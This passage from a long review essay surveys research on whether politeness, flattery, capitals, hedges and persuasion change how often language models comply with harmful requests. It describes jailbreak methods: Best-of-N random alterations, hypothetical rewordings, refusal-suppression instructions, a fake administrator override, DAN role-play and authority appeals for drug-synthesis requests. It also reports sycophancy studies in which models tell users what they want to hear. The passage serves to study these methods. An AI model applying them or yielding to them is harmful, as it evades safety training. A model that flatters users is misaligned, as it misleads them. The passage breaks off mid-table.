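In October 2025, a researcher working in a personal capacity posted the third experiment, which placed each of nine short phrases in front of unchanged requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests meant to draw refusals. It covered six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: a small and a large one from each of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. This experiment measured the compliance rate, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge model.

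The flattery prefix told the model it was the best at this sort of thing and asked whether it could handle the request. Other prefixes threatened the model, appealed to guilt, offered a favour in return, told it to take a deep breath or asked it to write like a rigorous expert. The table shows how compliance changed relative to requests with no prefix.

| Prefix | gpt-oss | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
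|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | −33% | −14% | −15% |
| Guilt | −41% | −15% | −14% |
| Threat | −34% | −13% | −36% |
| Favour in return | −34% | +6% | −9% |
| Deep breath | −28% | +6% | −9% |
| Expert voice | −30% | +19% | +41% |

Flattery lowered compliance in all three families. Only the expert prefix reliably raised average compliance across all the models, but it lowered compliance for gpt-oss. Asking for an expert's voice also changes more than politeness, because it specifies what kind of answer to write.

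The researcher guarded against chance results more carefully than is usual in an informal test, running each combination 16 times at a temperature of 0.7 and applying a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. This correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so the p-value threshold for nine prefixes was about 0.0056. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the prefix had no effect. The expert prefix met the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0024.

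The evidence that flattery backfires is weaker. The post gives no separate significance test for flattery. It reports a standard error of about 18% of the average for SORRY-Bench, but it is unclear whether that figure accounts for the 16 repeats. If it does, the falls of 14% and 15% are well within the noise; otherwise, they could be real. These falls are also relative, so they do not show how many percentage points compliance fell.

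In the gpt-oss column, all nine prefixes lowered compliance by between 28% and 41%, including the advice to take a deep breath. Flattery was in the middle of that range, so its effect probably doesn't come from the compliment itself. These models may simply refuse more when any extra sentence comes before a harmful request, but the experiment didn't include a meaningless prefix of the same length to test this. The judge was also one of the two gpt-oss models under test, though it labelled the replies to every prefix.

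### Why the results differ

Rude requests did worse across the experiments. Vinay and colleagues found that impolite requests did worse than neutral ones in every model whose results left room for a difference to show. In Panda and Rai's results, scolding and threatening requests did worse than both neutral and polite ones, and the threat prefix lowered compliance in all three model families in the October 2025 test. A user who compares a courteous request with a hostile one will therefore usually find that the courteous one works better. That comparison could easily have led people to believe that politeness makes models more compliant, but it is equally consistent with hostility lowering compliance while courtesy has no effect.

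The experiments disagree mainly about polite and neutral requests, where only the oldest found a clear gain from politeness. Different starting points explain little of this disagreement. They could matter because a small push changes more replies when a model is undecided than when it nearly always refuses, and gpt-3.5-turbo started at a 77% success rate while the models in *Say It Differently* mostly started far lower. The z scale from signal detection theory allows for this. On that scale, the rise from 77% to 94% is a shift of 0.82. The same shift from the neutral HarmBench rate of 10.4% would give about 33%, but polite requests there succeeded only 7.8% of the time.

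The difference between the models is a better explanation. The first experiment shares no models with the later two, which have three in common (Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) and broadly agree about flattery. OpenAI's models from 2022 and 2023 may have responded to courtesy in a way that later models do not. But the effect was not stable even in gpt-3.5-turbo, where it disappeared under a different system prompt.

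The choice of sentences could explain much of the remaining difference. Vinay and colleagues used one polite sentence, which a model had picked partly because it seemed likely to succeed. Panda and Rai used a template and hundreds of rewrites, so the quirks of any one sentence affected their averages less.

The three experiments also tested different kinds of deference. One added "please" and turned a command into a question, another used formal and grateful phrasing, and the third paid a compliment. None tested thanks or eager words such as "gladly" on their own, so the advice to use them remains untested.

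On this evidence, adding polite or servile language to a neutrally worded harmful request does not reliably make a recent model more likely to comply. There could still be a small effect in either direction, because the experiments could not reliably detect a change of one or two percentage points. They also used only harmful requests, so they cannot show whether politeness reduces false refusals, which is probably what most polite users care about.

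### Politeness and the accuracy of answers

Researchers have studied whether politeness improves accuracy more often than whether it reduces refusals. Yin and colleagues gave models 5,700 multiple-choice questions in English at eight levels of politeness. From the most polite wording to the rudest, GPT-3.5's score fell from 60.0% to 51.9%, and Llama 2 70B's fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 75.8% with the most polite wording and 76.5% with the rudest. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found the opposite pattern in GPT-4o, which scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, and the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

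Larger tests have mostly found small effects that depend on the model. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) tested 570 questions in seven tones and found that accuracy varied by about two points or less for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 11 to 12 points for two smaller models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The smaller models scored lowest with extreme tones, GPT-5-nano with threats and Flash Lite with lavish flattery. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) gave the same four models new prefixes of similar length and told them to reason step by step. No model's accuracy varied by more than three points, though answer length varied by up to 44%. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared tones for three models on six subjects and found four significant differences in 54 comparisons, when chance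 alone would produce two or three.

A small average effect can hide large effects on single questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each with "Please" and 100 times each with "I order you". GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions differed by as much as 60 points, with "Please" doing better on some and "I order you" on others. These differences almost entirely cancelled out over the whole set. If refusals behave the same way, adding "please" can get one refused request answered without helping with the next.

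The effect of polite wording on ratings of overall quality is no more consistent. In *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Mehta, Saxena and colleagues scored 22,500 replies from five models on qualities such as clarity and depth. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, but the best style was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that tone and performance have no stable relationship.

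These results don't settle whether polite or servile wording lowers refusal rates. Models seldom refuse exam questions, which are harmless, so accuracy mostly reflects whether a model gets the answer right. When a model does refuse, these tests generally count the refusal as a wrong answer. Llama 2's sharp drop at the rudest level may therefore be partly a rise in refusals, especially as the version without chat training fell only from 54.7% to 51.2%. Accuracy and compliance can also move in opposite directions. In the October 2025 prefix test, a flattering sentence lowered compliance with harmful requests but raised scores on a programming benchmark by 3.6%, a gain close to the margin of error.

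## Do capital letters make a model more likely to comply?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether capitalizing words for emphasis reduces refusals. Such a test would send a model harmful requests in normal case, then the same requests with a word or two in capitals. Related research doesn't show that capitals lower refusal rates. It has measured how capitals affect a model's attention, its accuracy and its choice between two harmless instructions, and has used random capitals as one part of an automated attack.

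A user can capitalize one word for emphasis ("Summarise this article in THREE sentences"), type the whole request in capitals, or mix the cases at random ("sUmmArisE thIs aRticLe"). Capitalizing one word marks it as more important than the others. A request typed entirely in capitals emphasizes no particular word, though a reader may feel shouted at. Random case emphasizes nothing and mostly makes the text harder to read. An experiment on one of these is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

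### How capitals change the model's input

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. Common strings of letters usually have their own token, while the tokenizer builds rarer ones from shorter tokens. "RUNNING" is much rarer than "running", so many tokenizers split it. The table shows examples from *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026).

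| Model | running | RUNNING | RuNnInG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | running | RUNNING | Ru + N + n + In + G |
| Llama 3 | running | RUN + NING | Ru + N + n + In + G |
| Mistral 7B | running | R + UN + NING | Ru + N + n + In + G |

Gemma 2 has one token for "RUNNING" and another for "running", and it has to learn from its training text that the two mean nearly the same thing. Capitals therefore always change the input, and in principle they could change any feature of the reply, including whether the model refuses. Synonyms and spelling mistakes also change the tokens, so this change alone gives no reason to expect more compliance rather than less.

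### Stressing a word

Dillitzer and colleagues tested how capitals affect attention, the calculation that sets how much each token influences the processing of the others. They put the correct answer in capitals in exam questions and reading passages. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer's share of attention rose by about two percentage points, and every other text model without a separate reasoning stage showed a similar shift. Accuracy often rose too. On one set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy went from 29.6% to 44.4% when the correct answer was in capitals and everything else was in lower case.

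The capitals in this experiment revealed the answer, so the gain in accuracy is unsurprising. The experiment is good evidence that capitals affect these models' answers, but it doesn't show that the models follow capitalized instructions more faithfully, and it included no harmful requests.

Alternating upper and lower case within the answer drew more attention than full capitals but generally lowered accuracy, by as much as 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-7B solved 11.9% in normal case and 17.0% with the key words in capitals. It did equally well with everything in lower case, so emphasis is a poor explanation for the improvement.

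Extra attention to a capitalized word could easily work against the user in a harmful request. Capitalizing the word for the harmful thing might make the request easier to recognize and refuse, while capitals on an incidental word, such as the number of sentences requested, would have little obvious bearing on the decision.

The interview participant who recommended capitals, P14, used them to create urgency. *Prompt framing changes LLM performance and safety* tested nine prefixes, including a sentence in normal case saying that the request was time-critical. Compared with no prefix, that sentence lowered compliance with unsafe requests by 34% for gpt-oss, 19% for Llama 3.1 and 3% for Qwen 2.5. Capitals might convey urgency differently, but these results suggest that urgency is an unpromising way to reduce refusals.

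Many leading models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Dillitzer and colleagues report that capitals barely affect two small models of this kind, but the result is weak because something seems to have gone wrong with the test. With normal capitalization, the two models scored 3.7% and 0.3% on questions with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. Capitals could hardly lower scores that close to zero, and if a model could not register a correct answer, it would not show a gain either.

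### Whole instructions in capitals

Anand's informal test, *Does SHOUTING at LLMs help?*, comes closer to measuring obedience. The system prompt told each model to reply with the single token "42". The user's message, written either in normal case or entirely in capitals, told the model to ignore that and give today's date. Anand reports that models that generally obeyed the system prompt, including o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 3 Beta, followed the user about 2% to 3% more often when the message was in capitals. Capitals made little difference to models that often ignored the system prompt anyway.

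Anand tested only ten items per model and warns that the data are not strong. With ten items, one changed reply moves a model's score by ten percentage points, so an effect of two or three points can only be an average over several models. If a model followed the user in five of ten trials in normal case and six of ten in capitals, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −33 to +53 points, treating the trials as independent. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 53% would take more than 4,300 replies for each version, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

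The grouping of the models could also create an apparent effect. Anand found the increase among models that had mostly obeyed the system prompt. A model that obeyed it in all ten normal-case trials could not obey more often in the next ten, so any random change would look as if the capitals had worked. Repeating the normal-case version would show how large a change to expect from chance.

Even if the effect in this test were well established, it would be weak evidence about refusals. Neither "42" nor the date is harmful, so the model only has to decide which of two people to obey. Capitals might help by making it clearer that the user wants the second instruction to replace the first. A model that refuses a harmful request has usually understood what the user wants and is trained to decline anyway, so making the request clearer or more insistent doesn't remove the reason for refusing.

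Capitals don't seem to make much difference to ordinary tasks. In *UPPERCASE IS ALL YOU NEED*, Andersson, Baudry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 163 programming tasks, each described once in normal case and once in capitals. The paper is a joke written for a conference of spoof research, but its counts are usable. The model solved 143 tasks in normal case and 142 in capitals. It solved four tasks only in capitals, so it must have solved five only in normal case. The model attempted each version once, so these nine differences could be random variation or small effects that cancel out.

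Word counts in the same paper may help explain why people associate capitals with jailbreaks. In a collection of 448 jailbreak prompts, Andersson and colleagues counted "DAN" 163 times and "ALWAYS" 115 times. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is an invented character without restrictions that users ask a model to play. Anyone who copied such a prompt successfully would have seen capitals in a working jailbreak, even if the role-play alone caused the success. Google's official guide to prompting also recommends capitals for important points, though Andersson and colleagues note that it gives no data to support this advice.

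### Random capitals in repeated attacks

The highest success rates for any attack involving capitals come from Best-of-N, which sends a model many randomly altered copies of a request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested 159 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if at least one copy drew a harmful reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful replies to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered copies of each request and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o's success rate with 10,000 copies was 89%.

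Hughes and colleagues combined random capitals with two other kinds of alteration, so these rates can't be attributed to capitals. The rates are also for thousands of attempts, so a user who types one request in odd capitals should not expect a similar chance of success. Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged replies by hand, which protects the results from the judge errors that can build up over so many attempts. They counted incomplete harmful answers as successes.

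With 500 attempts per request, altered copies succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered ones, depending on the model, so repetition alone does not explain the results. This is probably because each altered copy is a slightly different input with its own chance of producing a harmful reply. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has a 30% chance of success and the rest have none. A single random copy then succeeds 0.03% of the time, but 10,000 random copies produce at least one success about 95% of the time. Resending the original request would never succeed if its own chance were zero.

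Hughes and colleagues found no pattern of capitals that consistently worked better than others, which suggests that the capitals themselves were not what made the models comply. Models given lists of successful and unsuccessful copies could not describe a difference between them, but this check is fairly weak because a language model could miss a subtle pattern. Repeating the successful copies was a better test. At the normal level of randomness, the same text produced a harmful reply only about 30% of the time, so many of the original successes were partly luck.

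Hughes and colleagues also found that success rates grew in a regular way as the number of attempts, N, increased. They described the growth with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants for each model. The two rates given above for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, imply that b is about 0.28. The formula would predict a rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts. A developer could use the curve to estimate the risk from a persistent attacker without running every attempt. For text, forecasts of the rate at 10,000 attempts based on 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

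In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli disputed the power law, arguing that the shape of the curve depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the share that had not yet succeeded would shrink exponentially. In practice, the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, so progress slows.

Biroli's model gives each request a baseline resistance and each alteration a random extra barrier. The share of failures falls roughly in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is the number of alterations tried per request. The exponent ν grows slowly with N, whereas in a true power law it would stay fixed. After fitting the model to at most 100 alterations per request, Biroli could predict the results for 10,000. Earlier researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth, which Biroli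 attributes to test sets with a limited number of requests.

The 2024 results give some support to this view. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, as they would be if the exponent were growing. However, Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens instead of changing letters. Biroli reports that the model's structure also holds for altered characters, but it is less certain that the same curve describes the much larger models in the original experiment.

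The dispute matters to developers who want to forecast an attack, but it has no bearing on whether capitals make a model more likely to comply. Both analyses treat the alterations as random draws, and neither treats capitals as especially persuasive.

### The override command

The best anecdote about capitals is P20's account of getting past a content filter with a fake administrator's command, a technique that Inie and colleagues call a "strong arm attack". The capitals may not explain its success, because the message also falsely claimed authority and asked again for a phrase that the filter had just blocked. A second attempt might have succeeded by chance in any wording.

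There is some evidence that a claim of authority can raise compliance without capitals. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that appeals to an expert's authority raised average compliance with requests about restricted substances from 25% to 35%. But in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), three of four small models refused more often when the user claimed to be a lawyer or to work for a supreme court.

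If capitals work only by making a false claim of authority look more official, they should increase compliance when a request includes such a claim but not otherwise. An experiment could test this with four versions of each request. Two versions would add a false claim of authority, one in normal case and one in capitals. The other two would add a neutral sentence of the same length, written in the same two ways. The request itself would not change. The table gives invented compliance rates.

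| Added sentence | Normal case | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 5% |
| False claim of authority | 10% | 16% |

In this example, the claim of authority raises compliance by five points in normal case. Capitals add nothing to the neutral sentence but add six points to the claim. Statisticians call this an interaction, and calculate it as the difference between the two effects:

(16 − 10) − (5 − 5) = 6 percentage points

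Compliance would rise in both rows if capitals worked on their own, and would be the same in both columns if only the claim mattered. An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because it combines the random error of four rates. With these rates, the experimenter would need about 700 independent replies per version, or 2,800 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% significance level.

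A fifth version could put the claim in alternating case, which is just as unusual as full capitals but doesn't look official. If it raised compliance as much as full capitals did, unfamiliar tokens would explain the increase better than emphasis would. To test the effect of stressing particular words in a request, the experimenter would leave out the added sentence and capitalize different words in turn, including the one that names the harm. Adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones would show whether capitals also change how often the model wrongly refuses.

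## Does removing hedges make a model refuse less?

Advice against hedging can refer to three changes. A user can delete hedges from the request, the model can leave hedges out of its answer, or the user can add an instruction that forbids the model to hedge or decline. The table shows each with a harmless request.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The user deletes hedges from the request | "Perhaps you could summarise this article, if possible." | "Summarise this article." |
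| The model leaves hedges out of its answer | "The article is fairly persuasive, but it depends on the reader." | "The article is persuasive." |
| The user forbids hedging | "Is this article persuasive?" | "Is this article persuasive? Answer yes or no, with no qualifications." |

The tactic described earlier is to delete hedges from the request. Researchers have learned more about hedged answers and explicit instructions, and readers can easily mistake those results for evidence about the tactic.

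Hedging and refusal are separate behaviors, since a model can answer a question in full with many caveats or refuse it without any. *Jagged Judges* (2026) scores them on separate five-point scales, counting caveats and opposing arguments as hedging and declining to help as refusal. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one list of phrases for safety refusals, such as "I can't help", and another for gaps in knowledge, such as "I don't know". Li and colleagues coded the refusals of 16 models and found no hedging in them.

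Removing hedges also partly conflicts with being polite, since many polite forms, such as "could you", are hedges. The polite wording that raised compliance in gpt-3.5-turbo was a courteous question, so that result is as much evidence against removing hedges as it is for courtesy.

### Turning commands into questions

No published experiment appears to have deleted hedges from harmful requests while keeping everything else the same. The nearest test is in *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, all written as commands. It also includes 20 rewordings of each request. Six of these change the writing style, and one of the six turns the command into a question.

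The reworded requests went to eight models, and a small language model trained on human labels judged the replies. A reply counted as compliance if it gave substantial help, even if it began with an ethical warning. The table shows the results for commands and questions.

| Model | Compliance with commands | Change with questions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | −1 |
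| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | −1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −13 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | −11 |

With one reply to each of 440 requests, chance could easily produce a difference of five or six points, so the changes for the first five models are too small to interpret. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat complied less with questions than with commands, as we would expect if removing hedges reduces refusals. But Mistral and OpenChat complied with two-thirds of the commands, so we can learn little from them about models that usually refuse.

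The questions may also have changed the task. A model that is asked a question about an advertisement, instead of being told to write it, can respond with general advice rather than a finished text. The judge could then record less compliance even if the model had not refused.

Of the six writing styles, only the question form lowered average compliance across the eight models, by about 4 points. Slang raised it by about 1 point, misspellings by 3, uncommon dialects by 5, role play by 11 and technical terms by between 13 and 14. Only technical terms raised compliance in every model, by 8 to 19 points. The effect of slang varied widely between models, from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 12.

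A question also differs from a hedged command. "Can you summarise this article?" is a standard way to ask for a summary and expresses no doubt about whether the user wants one. "Summarise this article, if possible" is a command with a hedge that explicitly allows for the model not doing it. Xie and colleagues did not test hedges such as "if possible", "maybe" or "perhaps", so their results would apply to those words only if models treat all softened requests alike.

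### Eight grammatical forms

A more recent experiment, *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), found that models refused commands more than questions. The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including questions in the past, present and future tenses, an indirect statement and a hypothetical. A harmless example of a hypothetical is "If someone wanted to summarise this article, how would they do it?"

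The researchers tested 16 open models and counted a request as a success if at least one of ten replies was harmful. The hypothetical form had the highest success rate in every model, beating the plain command by between 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Every form had ten attempts, so the comparison avoids the unequal counting that spoils some jailbreak studies. The gaps are still larger than a user would see with a single attempt. For Gemma 2 2B, a small model studied separately, the gap was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 with one.

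The single-attempt results for Gemma 2 2B also include 100 harmless requests on similar subjects. The table shows how many requests of each kind the model refused.

| Form | Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | Harmless requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 100 | 25 |
| Indirect statement | 98 | 30 |
| Present-tense question | 89 | 16 |
| Hypothetical | 76 | 8 |

The hypothetical form reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. In signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) has no finite value for the commands, because the model refused all the harmful ones, but the indirect statements are a good substitute. Between statements and hypotheticals, bias (c) rises from about −0.76 to 0.35, a large shift towards answering. Sensitivity falls from about 2.6 to 2.1, a drop small enough to be chance with 100 requests of each kind. For this model, the hypothetical form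 therefore mostly made refusals less likely, whether or not the request was harmful. A user with a harmless request that sounded dangerous would have been more likely to get an answer with the hypothetical form than with a blunt command.

These results are the opposite of what the advice to remove hedges predicts, but they don't show that adding hedges reduces refusals. A hypothetical is more tentative than a command, but it also doesn't state that the user wants the thing done. A model could be responding to that difference in apparent intention rather than to the softer tone, as may have happened with the fearful rewrites in *Say It Differently*.

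The present-tense question is closer to an ordinary polite request, and Gemma 2 2B complied with 11 of 100 harmful questions but none of the commands. Xie and colleagues found no such advantage for questions. The studies used different models and requests, and the wording of the questions may also have mattered, since "Can you tell me how to do this?" and "How do people do this?" are both questions but only the first asks the model for a favour. The models also started from very different compliance rates. Gemma 2 2B refused every harmful command, so a new wording could only raise its compliance, whereas Mistral and OpenChat complied often enough that a new wording could substantially lower theirs.

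### How certain the user sounds

Several experiments have varied how confident a user sounds, but they measured accuracy or agreement, not refusals. The oldest, *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), tested 50 expressions of certainty or uncertainty by adding them to trivia questions. GPT-3 answered 47% of questions correctly after expressions that weakened a claim, such as "I think it's", and 40% after expressions that strengthened it, such as "I'm certain it's". GPT-4 showed a smaller gap in the same direction, 82.2% versus 79.3%. The expression came just before the model's answer, so it worked more like the start of that answer than like a hedge in a request. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that confident prompts get better answers.

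Later researchers have mostly studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models to choose between two options after the user had leaned towards one of them with low, medium or high certainty. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

S = log₁₀ (P₊ / P₋)

P₊ is the share of cases in which the model chooses a given option when the user leans towards it, and P₋ is the share when the user leans away from it. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model chooses the option ten times as often when the user favours it. Scores generally rose with the user's certainty, most consistently when the user put the opinion as a command. In a test that compared two written answers, Llama 4 Scout's score for commands rose from 0.28 at low certainty,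 where it was about twice as likely to choose an option if the user favoured it, to 1.83 at high certainty, where it was nearly 70 times as likely. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, tended to move away from the user's view on contested yes-or-no questions when the user sounded very certain.

A similar experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives a reason to doubt that certainty alone explains the pattern. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with plain statements, beliefs ("I believe...") and convictions ("I am convinced..."). Questions produced almost no sycophancy. On the scale of the paper's statistical model, where higher numbers mean more sycophancy, plain statements scored −0.14, beliefs 0.72 and convictions 0.82. The researchers describe this as a steady rise with certainty. But "I believe" is usually a hedge,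 and adding it to a plain statement raised sycophancy much more than strengthening it to "I am convinced" did. Deleting the hedge would therefore have made the model less sycophantic. The user's expression of a personal view may have mattered most.

The largest of these experiments found that models agreed more often with tentative users. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The user proposed an option and ended with either "right?" or "maybe?", and the model had to reply yes or no. "Maybe?" drew more agreement in nearly every model, by an average of 21 to 30 percentage points depending on how the rest of the question was phrased. Some of the models were released as late as autumn 2026, so its evidence is much more current than most evidence about wording.

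Part of the gap arises because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which a model can reasonably agree with for either name. To limit this problem, Parikh also tested "I should go with Luna, maybe?" In that version, models agreed 71% of the time with a neutral question, 75% with "maybe?" and 54% with "right?" The hedge added only about four points, and most of the 21-point gap between "maybe?" and "right?" came from models agreeing less often with "right?" than with the neutral question.

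However, when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by an average of 24 points over the neutral question. A firm statement can therefore increase agreement in the same model in which a confident "right?" reduces it, so confidence does not consistently make models more or less agreeable.

Inferring how wording affects refusal from how it affects agreement is also a large step. A user who sounds certain about a cat's name reveals which answer would please them, and a model can give that answer without causing harm. Deleting "maybe" from a harmful request, or writing the request in capitals, does not remove the reason to refuse it. Parikh's method could not have detected a refusal anyway, because it does not distinguish a "no" from a reply that declines to answer.

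### Demanding a direct answer

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a paper that a high school student posted on the forum LessWrong, is about hedging in models' answers rather than refusals. The student wrote 50 objective questions, such as the boiling point of water, and 50 subjective ones, such as whether remote work is better than office work. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question once at each of three levels of "imperativeness", giving 900 replies.

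The medium level was the question alone. The low level added a polite request for the model's perspective and an invitation to share caveats. The high level included a demand for a straight answer with "No maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o mini scored the hedging in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment). The table shows the average scores.

| Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
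| Subjective | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Objective | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

For subjective questions, the score fell from 2.38 when the prompt asked for caveats to 0.43 when it demanded directness, a very large drop of 2.67 standard deviations. About two-fifths of that drop is the difference between asking for caveats and asking the bare question, which scored 1.59. For a user who wants directness, the fairer comparison is between the bare question and the demand.

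Those numbers mostly show that the models followed instructions about style. The student says the demanding version avoids explicit instructions against hedging, but its request for "no qualifiers" is one. The student also acknowledges that the versions differ in content as well as tone. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a blunt tone from that of telling the models what kind of answer to give.

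The scores are good enough to support a difference this large. A human rater gave the same score as GPT-4o mini for 67 of 100 sampled answers and came within one point for 92. Each model answered each version only once, so results for single questions are unreliable. But each average covers 150 answers, so chance variation should largely cancel out.

The experiment included no harmful requests, so it provides no evidence about safety refusals. A few replies suggest that the effect is limited even for opinion questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that eating meat is unethical, then called its own unqualified answer misleading. Gemini sometimes acknowledged the demand for a direct answer and explained why it would not give one. The student did not measure accuracy, so the more direct answers may have been no more accurate, and an unhedged answer to a contested question can easily mislead a reader.

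### Telling a model not to refuse

Instructions that forbade the usual language of refusal got some early models to answer more harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested this on 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. With the requests alone, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% and Claude v1.3 to none. When they added rules against common ways of refusing, the rates rose to 25% for GPT-4 and 16% for Claude v1.3.

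They also reversed the rules to encourage refusal language, and neither model gave a harmful answer, so the extra text alone probably didn't cause the increase. However, the rates are rough because the test used only 32 requests, and the rise for Claude v1.3 amounts to five of them.

Unlike deleting a hedge, this method adds a new instruction about what the reply may contain, and that instruction conflicts directly with the model's training to refuse. A user who changes "Could you perhaps summarise this article?" to "Summarise this article" adds no such restriction. The 2023 result is therefore not evidence that removing hedges reduced refusals, even for the models of that time.

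It is also a poor guide to current models. Developers have had more than three years to train against known attacks. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also rarely apologize when they refuse, so telling them not to apologize would change little. Researchers are also testing safety training that depends less on stock phrases. For example, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training replies that contain a standard refusal phrase with replies that only explain why the model refuses.

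Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other methods still worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether attacks that a model can resist individually may succeed in combination. If a combination succeeded, it would be even harder to attribute the success to the wording of the request.

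### How far the evidence supports the tactic

There is no good evidence that removing hedges from a request makes a current model refuse less. The best support for the idea is that three older models complied more with commands than with questions, though two of them complied with most harmful commands. The more recent comparison of grammatical forms suggests the opposite. Neither experiment tested ordinary hedges, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

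A direct test would need to change the hedge while keeping the courtesy, grammar and task the same. For example, an experimenter could compare "Please summarise this article in three sentences" with the same request followed by "if possible". "If possible" should be tested separately from "maybe" or "perhaps", because it explicitly permits the model not to do the task. If only "if possible" increased refusals, that permission would be a better explanation than the tentative tone.

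## Does wording matter less than persuasion?

Persuasion usually adds something to a request that a change of tone does not, such as a reason for asking, a relationship with the user or a history of earlier requests. In the largest experiment on persuasion and refusals, compliance rose by 36 percentage points when the model had already granted a similar request, but by only seven when the request included praise, the technique closest to servile language. This suggests that tone matters less than persuasion, but the experiment was not designed to compare the two, and some of its results are hard to reconcile with such a simple conclusion.

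The persuasion principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studies why people agree to requests. People are more likely to say yes to an expert (authority), to someone they like (liking) and to someone who has done them a favour (reciprocity). They also tend to stay consistent with what they have already done (commitment), want things that are running out (scarcity), copy other people (social proof) and favour members of their own group (unity).

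### Seven principles and three reasoning models

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro, Cialdini and colleagues tested all seven principles on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer.

In every request, the researchers asked a model how to make a regulated substance. They began with official US lists of controlled drugs and of chemicals used to make them, sorted the substances by type and ran a pilot test on each one. They then chose an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor chemical. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of the three models, six substances, seven principles and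 two prompt types, for a total of 126,000.

A judge model scored each reply as no compliance, partial compliance (some of the method, without key details) or full compliance. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, a news report that includes interviews with the researchers, that these scores correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, who checked a random sample of 70 conversations. Dolan also reports that the published rates count compliance "in some capacity", so they rise when flat refusals become partial or full answers, but not when partial answers become full ones.

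The table combines the results for all three models and six substances, and each rate covers 9,000 conversations. The descriptions of the prompts are based on the researchers' published examples.

| Principle | Control prompt | Prompt with the principle | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A stranger asks | A famous scientist asks | 25% | 35% |
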